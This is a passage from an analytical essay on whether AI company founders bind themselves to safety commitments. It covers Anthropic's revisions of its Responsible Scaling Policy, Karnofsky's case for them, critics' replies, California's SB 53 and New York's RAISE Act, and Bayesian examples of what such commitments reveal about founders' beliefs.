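| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities | In an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
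| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever its safeguards did not keep risks acceptable | If a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals had strong safeguards | In other situations, though it must report on the risks |

Anthropic kept its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It turned the more demanding safeguards, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

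Anthropic also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models, including some that only its staff can use. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trustees must both approve the report. The Roadmap sets public goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal as becoming at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

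Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It did not restore the general promise to pause. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promise to delay when ahead applies only if the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. The promise to match careful rivals does not apply if even one leading rival is careless.

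### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he had worked on the original idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his family gains if the company does well. He explained his reasons on the day Anthropic published version 3.0.

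Karnofsky denies that the policy was ever meant to tie Anthropic to the mast, an image he uses himself. He and METR wanted such policies to make companies build safeguards faster, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and create more agreement about the risks. They did not count on any company pausing alone, and in its original proposal METR suggested an escape clause that would apply if reckless rivals pressed ahead. Karnofsky accepts that many people thought the policy was more binding, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

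Karnofsky also argues that a rigid rule can commit a company to the wrong action. To meet its own security standard, Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it distracted the company from many smaller and duller weaknesses. He is more positive about the rules meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make weapons. Many teams had to cooperate to meet them, and he believes the models are much harder to trick as a result. He concludes that a promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

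The safeguards for the next levels did not look achievable. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet such a standard in time only by pausing, perhaps for years.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because some rivals are close behind and would see it as an opportunity. It might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he doubts that it would. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that its newest model would not help someone make a biological weapon. Nine months later, after a good deal of research, it had not been able to show that the model was dangerous either. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time,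 and he fears that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks Anthropic does good that its rivals would not, through its safety research and its example.

His last argument matters most for the theory of self-binding. If Anthropic's staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready in time, though he does not think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions. His account is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but it also supports the change he wanted.

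### Rules that depend on the company's own tests

Karnofsky's experience illustrates a general problem with rules that require a company to pause if a test finds danger. Such a rule takes away the company's choice to release a dangerous model, but still lets the company decide what the test finds. The company is then tempted to interpret the results in its own favor, which is harder to see than breaking the rule.

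A hypothetical example shows why a harsher penalty can make this worse. Suppose a company must pause if a model scores above a threshold. A new model's true score is 5 points above the threshold, but random error can shift the measured score by up to 25 points either way, with every amount equally likely. A test run honestly would trigger the pause 60% of the time.

The staff can lower the score by giving the model fewer attempts or choosing a test it happens to do badly on. Lowering it by b points has a disutility for them of b²/2, from discomfort and the risk of exposure, and makes a pause 2b percentage points less likely. If a pause would have a disutility for them of P, their best choice is b = 0.02P.

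| Cost of a pause to the staff | Points they take off the score | Chance that the rule triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 2 | 56% |
| 500 | 10 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20% |

This can happen without the staff lying. A founder who expected to misjudge a launch should expect to misjudge the tests too, because testing a model involves many choices that a reasonable person could make either way, and someone who dreads the answer can make most of them in the convenient direction without noticing.

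Anthropic's records show several places where this could happen. In 2023 the company planned to stop training if a model crossed a test threshold, then study whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write a new one. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the policy's public update log that some of its tests in 2024 had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which makes a model look less capable. Anthropic thought the risk was low, and nothing suggests that anyone left them out on purpose.

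The 2024 version of the policy contained a good defence against wishful testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections under this rule, without proof that it needed them. Those protections were manageable, but at the next thresholds the same rule would have required a pause, and the staff would have had a much stronger reason to feel sure that a model was far enough below them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It replaced the policy two weeks later.

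One remedy, which Karnofsky adopted, is to let the company keep working after an alarming finding. He expects staff to describe risks more honestly as a result. The table supports him, since the score is accurate when a pause does the company no harm. But the test was mostly meant to stop the company's work when the risks were alarming, and this remedy removes that function.

The alternative is to keep the penalty and have outside reviewers do the measuring. If they made it ten times as hard to understate the score, the staff in the example would understate it by only 2 points even when they stood to lose 1,000 from a pause. Anthropic argued in February that no well-established organisations existed for broad outside review. By the autumn METR was doing some of this review, with access to the company's private data. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in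 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A few days later, in a stock market filing of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met a related threshold, for AI doubling the pace of AI progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expects from future models, and it still does not think its newest released model meets the threshold.

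Karnofsky could point out that Anthropic admitted this when doing so no longer required a general pause. A critic could answer that the company reached a danger line less than nine months after withdrawing its promise to stop there. Both could be right, although METR's review and the legal risks of misleading investors also gave Anthropic reasons to be frank.

Version 3.4 still relies on the company's judgment. On 8 July, Anthropic redefined the same threshold so that AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count. The aim was sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But a company can also avoid crossing a threshold by redefining it as it gets close. The promise to delay when ahead also requires Anthropic to measure its own lead, and a company that wanted to continue could easily decide that its rivals were too close.

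### What the critics replied

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that the policy was never meant to bind. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast and that he should hold Anthropic to it. They cited the policy to reassure him when he complained that the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he found consistent over the years.

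Habryka also argues that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. However precise the written conditions looked, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time. A defender of the old policy answered that the conditions for pausing were clear, and that the company's freedom to rewrite them was a separate issue. But a Ulysses contract is supposed to limit that freedom, and clear conditions don't do so if the company can rewrite them.

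The policy still committed Anthropic to some extent. To change it, the company had to get its board to approve a revision, consult the trustees and publish the result, and it could expect the angry reaction it got. This made the policy a soft commitment, which held while keeping it was less of a burden than the embarrassment of dropping it. That was enough to make Anthropic build expensive and annoying safeguards, but not enough to make it accept a long pause.

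Other critics said people had relied on the promise, even choosing careers because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised that so few people specified who had promised what to whom. If people did join Anthropic for this reason, the promise helped the company recruit in 2023 and 2024, then lapsed before it became hard to keep.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. This is reasonable for most company policies, but it removes the main protection of a Ulysses contract, because the request comes from the later self whose judgment was in doubt.

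Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without adding Risk Reports. They came to see the change more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, and because Risk Reports give outsiders information that no other leading company provides in such an organised way.

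Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research there. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but this would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the danger from everyone else's. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think being honest about one's limits is better than making a promise one won't keep.

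As a fourth option, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide when the escape clause applied. The trustees, with help from a group such as METR, could have judged whether a rival was reckless enough to trigger it. Anthropic could still have been released from the promise, but only by convincing someone who did not own its shares. The new rule that the trustees must approve some Risk Reports is a step in this direction.

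### Corruption, learning, or the race

A founder who feared that the company would change its mind because of money might see the withdrawal as exactly that, though Karnofsky sees it as learning. Den Hartogh's test here is whether Anthropic had learned something by 2026 that would have changed the original promise.

Anthropic already knew about careless rivals, because it wrote the 2023 footnote to stop itself from using them as an excuse. It also knew that it might be unable to meet the higher standards. It warned in the 2023 policy that meeting them could require scientific breakthroughs, and it promised to pause if it could not meet them. The RAND report made that failure more likely, but it did not reveal a new kind of problem.

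Anthropic learned that tests are much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that governments would be slow to act. The ambiguity of tests is a good reason to replace fixed thresholds with broader arguments about safety, but a weaker reason to stop promising to pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous needs to be more cautious. The slow response from governments is a stronger reason to drop the promise. Anthropic had hoped to be able to coordinate with governments worldwide by the time it needed the most demanding safeguards. Without their help, a pause would do less good than it had imagined.

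A third explanation is that a promise can become unattractive to a well-meaning person simply because the time has come to keep it, even if that person has learned little since making it. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain is an example. Anthropic gives this kind of reason when it calls its difficulty a collective action problem, and the conditional promises in version 3.0 suit a company racing its competitors. This explanation fits the public evidence best, but it does not rule out greed, because a company that only wanted to keep selling would give the same reason.

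Internal documents could help distinguish between the explanations by showing whether staff raised these objections while the thresholds were still far away. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. If so, he began well before the difficult judgments of February 2026, but after Anthropic had become a valuable company.

It would also help to know what people who have the same information as Anthropic, but no shares in it, think. Researchers at GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasons and Habryka did not, but none of them had seen the private data. METR has seen some of it, so its opinion on whether Anthropic should have kept the promise would be more informative than theirs.

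If Anthropic had changed its policy only because it was learning, some of its discoveries should have made the policy stricter. The policy did become stricter about disclosure, but both major revisions loosened the rules on when to hold back. A company that was giving up its most demanding promises and keeping the easier ones would produce the same pattern.

Anthropic's behaviour since then counts somewhat in its favour. It has delayed its next training run, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up. No rule forced it to do either, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a company without a binding promise can still be careful. But Anthropic decided when to stop and will also decide when to resume. A better test will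 come if it ever has a clear lead, because its remaining promise would then require a delay it might not want.

### What California and New York add

A company's promise would be harder to break if the law enforced it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised in its framework to pause and then secretly carried on would break the law. The fine is small for a company of Anthropic's size, but a public lawsuit could do more damage.

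SB 53 lets a company decide what to promise. The company's framework must explain how it sets its danger thresholds and judges its safeguards, but the law does not set any thresholds or require anyone to pause. The law penalizes a company for breaking its current framework but allows it to rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

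SB 53 left Anthropic free to withdraw its promise to pause, which it did almost two months after the law came into force. The company calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the promise had been in that document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing its reasons, and it published them anyway.

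SB 53 offers some protection against dishonest tests. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could not safely publish a result it knew to be wrong. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover staff who had sincerely persuaded themselves, on evidence that looked respectable, that a model was harmless.

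New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature originally passed would also have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban, which would have applied whatever a company had promised and which no company could have repealed.

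Enforcing promises without requiring any particular promise may also encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer who knows that the attorney general can sue over a broken promise to pause will advise the company to make a vaguer one, or none. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum standard. They could also delay any weaker framework from taking effect for several months, as suggested above for stockholder votes against Anthropic's trust.

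## What self-binding reveals about a founder's beliefs

If lawyers persuade a company to make vaguer safety promises, outsiders may wrongly conclude that its founders have stopped worrying. They can just as easily read too much into a strict promise. A founder who binds himself may seem to expect a catastrophe, or to know that money will corrupt him, when his reasons were quite different.

### What binding can show

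Suppose a founder binds himself for the same reason as Ulysses, using a device that he expects to work. He must then believe that

d × h > c

where d is the chance that he would otherwise make a distorted choice, h is the harm he would expect from that choice, and c is everything he gives up by binding himself, including flexibility. An observer who knows c can infer that the product of d and h is larger than c, but not how large either of them is.

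Three hypothetical founders each count a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000, and each would have to give up 10 to bind themselves.

| Founder | Chance of a distorted launch | Chance that such a launch causes a catastrophe | Expected loss without binding | Binds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2% | 10% | 20 | Yes |
| Paul | 40% | 0.5% | 20 | Yes |
| Vera | 0.5% | 10% | 5 | No |

Nora puts the chance that a distorted launch ends in catastrophe twenty times as high as Paul does, yet they sign the same contract. Vera agrees with Nora about the danger but trusts herself more, so she doesn't sign. A founder could bind himself without even thinking about catastrophes. If he were 80% sure he would rush out a faulty product, and expected a loss of 25 from the resulting lawsuits and embarrassment, his expected loss would also be 20.

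A commitment is weaker evidence of a founder's beliefs when it requires less sacrifice. If binding required a sacrifice of only 0.1, someone whose expected loss was a hundredth of Nora's would still sign. The inference also assumes that founders understand what they are signing, which the gym members who accepted contradictory contracts apparently did not.

### Binding other people

Anyone who infers a founder's motives from the effects of a company's structure risks repeating an error Elster made about elections. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) traces how he changed his mind. By 2000 he called the suggestion a mistake and wrote, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He had noticed that elections can restrain voters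 and had inferred, without evidence, that voters adopted them for that purpose.

Elster says he was greatly influenced by a comment from his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially a form of self-binding.

According to Rothwell, he doubted that idea for two reasons. One part of a person can plan ahead and restrain the rest, but no group in a society has a special claim to speak for the whole, so the people who write a constitution mostly restrain others. A person can also let an outside force restrain him, but almost nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments. Rothwell thinks he gave up too much of his earlier view. In 1979 he had accepted that a smoker can bind himself by telling his friends that he will quit, because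 they will then make sarcastic comments if he smokes. A constitution can similarly make a breach embarrassing without making it impossible.

Elster's doubts apply less to a founder than to an electorate, because the same founder may hold power before and after the temptation arrives, and trustees, courts and attorneys general can restrain him from outside the company. He is more like the kings Spinoza compared to Ulysses in a passage Elster quotes. Those kings told their judges to uphold the law even against the king's own orders. Seip's remark is still a good reason to check whom an arrangement restrains.

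Most companies have several founders, which raises the question of whether a group can bind itself. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, considered why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains Holmes's answer. People cannot decide anything as a group until they agree on a procedure, and they will make no progress if that procedure is always open to revision. By making it hard to change, a constitution's framers enable later generations to act together.

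The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that constitutional rules are not really precommitment. Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular choice, but people who settle on a voting procedure are not trying to prevent any particular result. Waldron also pointed out that Ulysses was lucid first and enchanted later, whereas citizens disagree in good faith at both times, so nobody is entitled to treat the earlier majority as the community's true voice and the later one as madness. Finally, Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, but judges have to interpret abstract principles and so partly make the decisions themselves.

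Kis accepts these differences but still thinks a group can bind itself. Some procedures are more likely than others to lead to good decisions, even if everyone is calm and public-spirited, and a group can sensibly commit to one of them. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. Members of parliament are a tiny minority of citizens, and they too use their own judgment.

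If Kis is right, binding is weaker evidence of self-doubt. Founders who give a decision to a board may simply think boards decide better, without expecting anyone's judgment to become clouded. Disagreement within the group weakens the evidence further. Suppose seven founders each trust themselves completely but doubt some of the other six. All seven might sign an agreement that restrains everyone, and an outsider could mistake this for a sign that each of them doubts themselves. When Sutskever and Brockman demanded an "ironclad agreement" about control of OpenAI in 2017, they mainly wanted to restrain Musk.

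Founders may also want to restrain investors. Fried and Reiter identify three beliefs behind a company's choice to give mission guardians power over investors: that the company should benefit society as a whole, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to run it that way, and that guardians can represent society instead. A founder could hold all three beliefs and still trust himself completely. He might also worry about his successors. The staggered board elections that KSL describes at Anthropic will begin only after most of the founders have left, so they cannot restrain the founders.

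### Reassuring people and keeping control

A commitment can also benefit a founder by reassuring other people. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman observes that Anthropic sometimes calls its trust an experiment but mostly cites it as a reason to believe the company can put safety above profit. Recruits and regulators like to hear this, so even a founder who doesn't fear corruption would have a reason to create a trust.

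One clue is whether the commitment works only if other people know about it, as was true of the bet by Schelling's house buyer but not of Ulysses's ropes. If a founder privately signed a contract that limited his powers, and outsiders learned of it only years later, that would be excellent evidence that he distrusted himself. Anthropic publicised its trust but, as of early October 2026, had not published the trust agreement. A company that mainly wanted to reassure people might do the same, although there can be ordinary commercial reasons to keep such a document private.

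Founders may describe the same company differently to different people. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's stock market filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Investors would probably prefer that version and safety researchers the opposite one, so neither is very good evidence of what the founders privately believe.

Some arrangements mainly keep founders in charge. Anthropic's special founders' share, for example, gives its founders more power, so it is hardly a Ulysses contract. According to The Information, the company wanted to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. The share does restrain individual founders a little. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says that founders can lose their place in the voting group if they quit, sell too many shares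 or give the others "cause" to remove them.

Founders with no special worries about AI often keep control in similar ways. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually lets founders keep most of the votes. Shareholders do not seem to have suffered. He cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980 technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps only founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control, but these figures give little reason to see keeping control as a sacrifice.

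### A Bayesian example

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a commitment should change an observer's mind:

P(fear | binds) = P(binds | fear) × P(fear) / P(binds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of founders seriously fear their own corruption. Of these, 60% would make a commitment that requires little sacrifice and can be revoked. So would 30% of the other founders, to impress recruits or restrain their investors. Only 20% of the founders with the fear and 5% of those without it would make an irrevocable commitment that requires a large sacrifice.

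The table applies these percentages to 1,000 founders, of whom 300 have the fear and 700 do not.

| Commitment | Founders with the fear who sign | Founders without it who sign | Chance that a founder who signs has the fear | Chance that one who declines has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and revocable | 180 | 210 | 46% | 20% |
| Costly and irrevocable | 60 | 35 | 63% | 27% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often founders with the fear sign than founders without it. Founders with the fear are twice as likely to sign the easy commitment and four times as likely to sign the demanding one. Signing the demanding commitment is therefore better evidence of the fear, even though most founders who have the fear decline it. Even so, more than a third of the people who sign it don't have the fear.

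The two ratios can be multiplied only if the decisions to sign are independent, given whether the founder has the fear. In that case, a founder who signs both has a 77% chance of having the fear. In practice, a founder who signs one commitment to impress recruits has the same reason to sign another, so a company's many safety arrangements provide less evidence of the fear than they would if the decisions were independent.

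### What makes binding better evidence

Binding is better evidence of self-doubt if it requires a real sacrifice, because people who only want a good reputation will look for an easier commitment. The sacrifice also has to be relevant to the doubt. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares. Those shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price in November's listing. A founder who keeps the pledge to donate 80% would give away about $16 billion. This would be very generous, but it would not limit any decision about a model, and someone could make the same pledge without doubting his own judgment.

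A commitment is also better evidence of a founder's beliefs if it is hard to undo. A founder who distrusts his later self has a reason to close off easy exits, while one who wants only the reputation would rather keep them. But the commitment is evidence only if he expects it to hold. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes in politics, and why a popular president would obey constitutional limits that stand in his way. Similarly, a founder who expects staff and investors to support him regardless of the documents can sign almost any commitment without expecting it to constrain him.

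Limits on the founder's own powers are especially informative because a founder who only wanted to restrain investors or successors would not need them. A founder gives up more power by letting someone else interpret the commitment than by leaving exact instructions. Waldron doubted that a drinker who gives a friend his car keys has really bound himself, because the friend will use his own judgment about when to return them. Rothwell replies that losing control is the purpose of the arrangement. Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position to the friend because their job, according to the company's stock market filing, is to help ensure that it "responsibly balances its goals".

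A commitment is more informative if the founder makes it before the temptation is visible, when fewer critics are demanding reassurance and he has had less time to grow attached to the money. But promises about the distant future are easy to make, so an early promise that he can cancel later is still weak evidence.

| Arrangement | Sacrifice by the founders | Hard to undo? | Limits the founders' own powers? | Adopted early? |
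|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2015 | Ownership of what they built | Yes, because of charity law | Yes, although founders sat on the board | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Control of most board seats, but only later | Partly, and outsiders do not know all the terms | Yes, through the choice of directors | Mostly |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Little until a model became dangerous | No | Yes, until the board revised it | Yes |
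| Anthropic's founders' share, 2026 | Little or none | Yes, while at least three founders remain | No, it increases them | No |

OpenAI's history weakens what looks like the best evidence in the table, its nonprofit control. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic deliberately chose guardians who could override investors, whereas OpenAI has them because it began as a nonprofit, when it had no investors to override. A feature of an arrangement reveals a founder's beliefs only if he knew about the feature when he agreed to the arrangement. OpenAI's founders did choose to have no shareholders, and Altman's emails from 2015 show some concern about conflicts of interest. But they probably did not foresee that two attorneys general would hold them to that choice ten years later.

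Anthropic's founders chose to create their trust. Anthropic says it had been developing the trust "since the birth of Anthropic", when it had no product to launch. The trustees elect directors who could in principle replace the chief executive, and a founder who wanted only to restrain investors would have had reason to avoid that risk. But the trustees could at first elect only one of the five directors, and the founders may be able to overrule the trustees with the employees' help.

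The trust is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's founders thought their own decisions would need a check. Founders who fear their own corruption are, at a reasonable guess, two to four times as likely as others to create something like it. As evidence, the trust would then fall between the two invented commitments.

### Founders who do not bind themselves

An observer learns little when a founder declines to bind herself. In the Bayesian example, if she declines the demanding commitment, the chance that she fears her own corruption falls only from 30% to 27%, because four in five founders with that fear also decline.

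Her decision is even weaker evidence of what she thinks of the technology. Vera considers a reckless launch just as dangerous as Nora does. Other founders may underestimate how strongly money will tempt them, or know of no commitment device that would bind them. In the Philippine savings trial, the people who seemed most aware of their own bias were less likely to accept a weak commitment.

A worried founder may also think that binding one company is pointless or dangerous. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to quickly take any profitable opportunity that a company with guardians gives up. They also predict that, after the failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. A founder persuaded by this could reject guardians because she takes safety seriously.

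A company's structure can be a misleading guide to its founder's beliefs. Sutskever admitted in 2017 that expected wealth influenced his decisions, but a reader wouldn't guess this from the structure of his company, Safe Superintelligence, which has no guardians who can overrule investors.

Founders can also act cautiously without binding themselves. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video generators, although they were commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. These decisions are some evidence that its leaders care about risk, though image generators might also have been a poor use of scarce computing power. They provide almost no evidence of how far the founders trust themselves, because neither decision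 limited what they could decide later.

### When a founder loosens a commitment

A sincere founder would loosen a commitment if he learned that it was doing more harm than good, though critics often conclude that money corrupted him or that he never meant it. If he originally feared that he would be corrupted, loosening the commitment may even mean that his fear was justified.

Among the founders who signed the commitment that was easy to make, 46% fear their own corruption. Suppose that once the commitment starts to hurt, 80% of the founders without this fear and 70% of those with it drop the commitment. Suppose also that half of the fearful founders who drop it do so because money has distorted their judgment, and half because they have learned something. The chance that a founder who drops the commitment had the fear is then 43%, only slightly lower than before. Even if he did have the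 fear, an observer cannot tell from this whether he was corrupted or learned something. Keeping the commitment is more informative, because it raises the chance that he has the fear to 56%.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause should therefore only slightly change an observer's view of what its founders believed in 2023. Anyone who read the policy then could see that the board was free to revise it, and an observer who gave the promise little weight for that reason has already accounted for most of what the withdrawal revealed.
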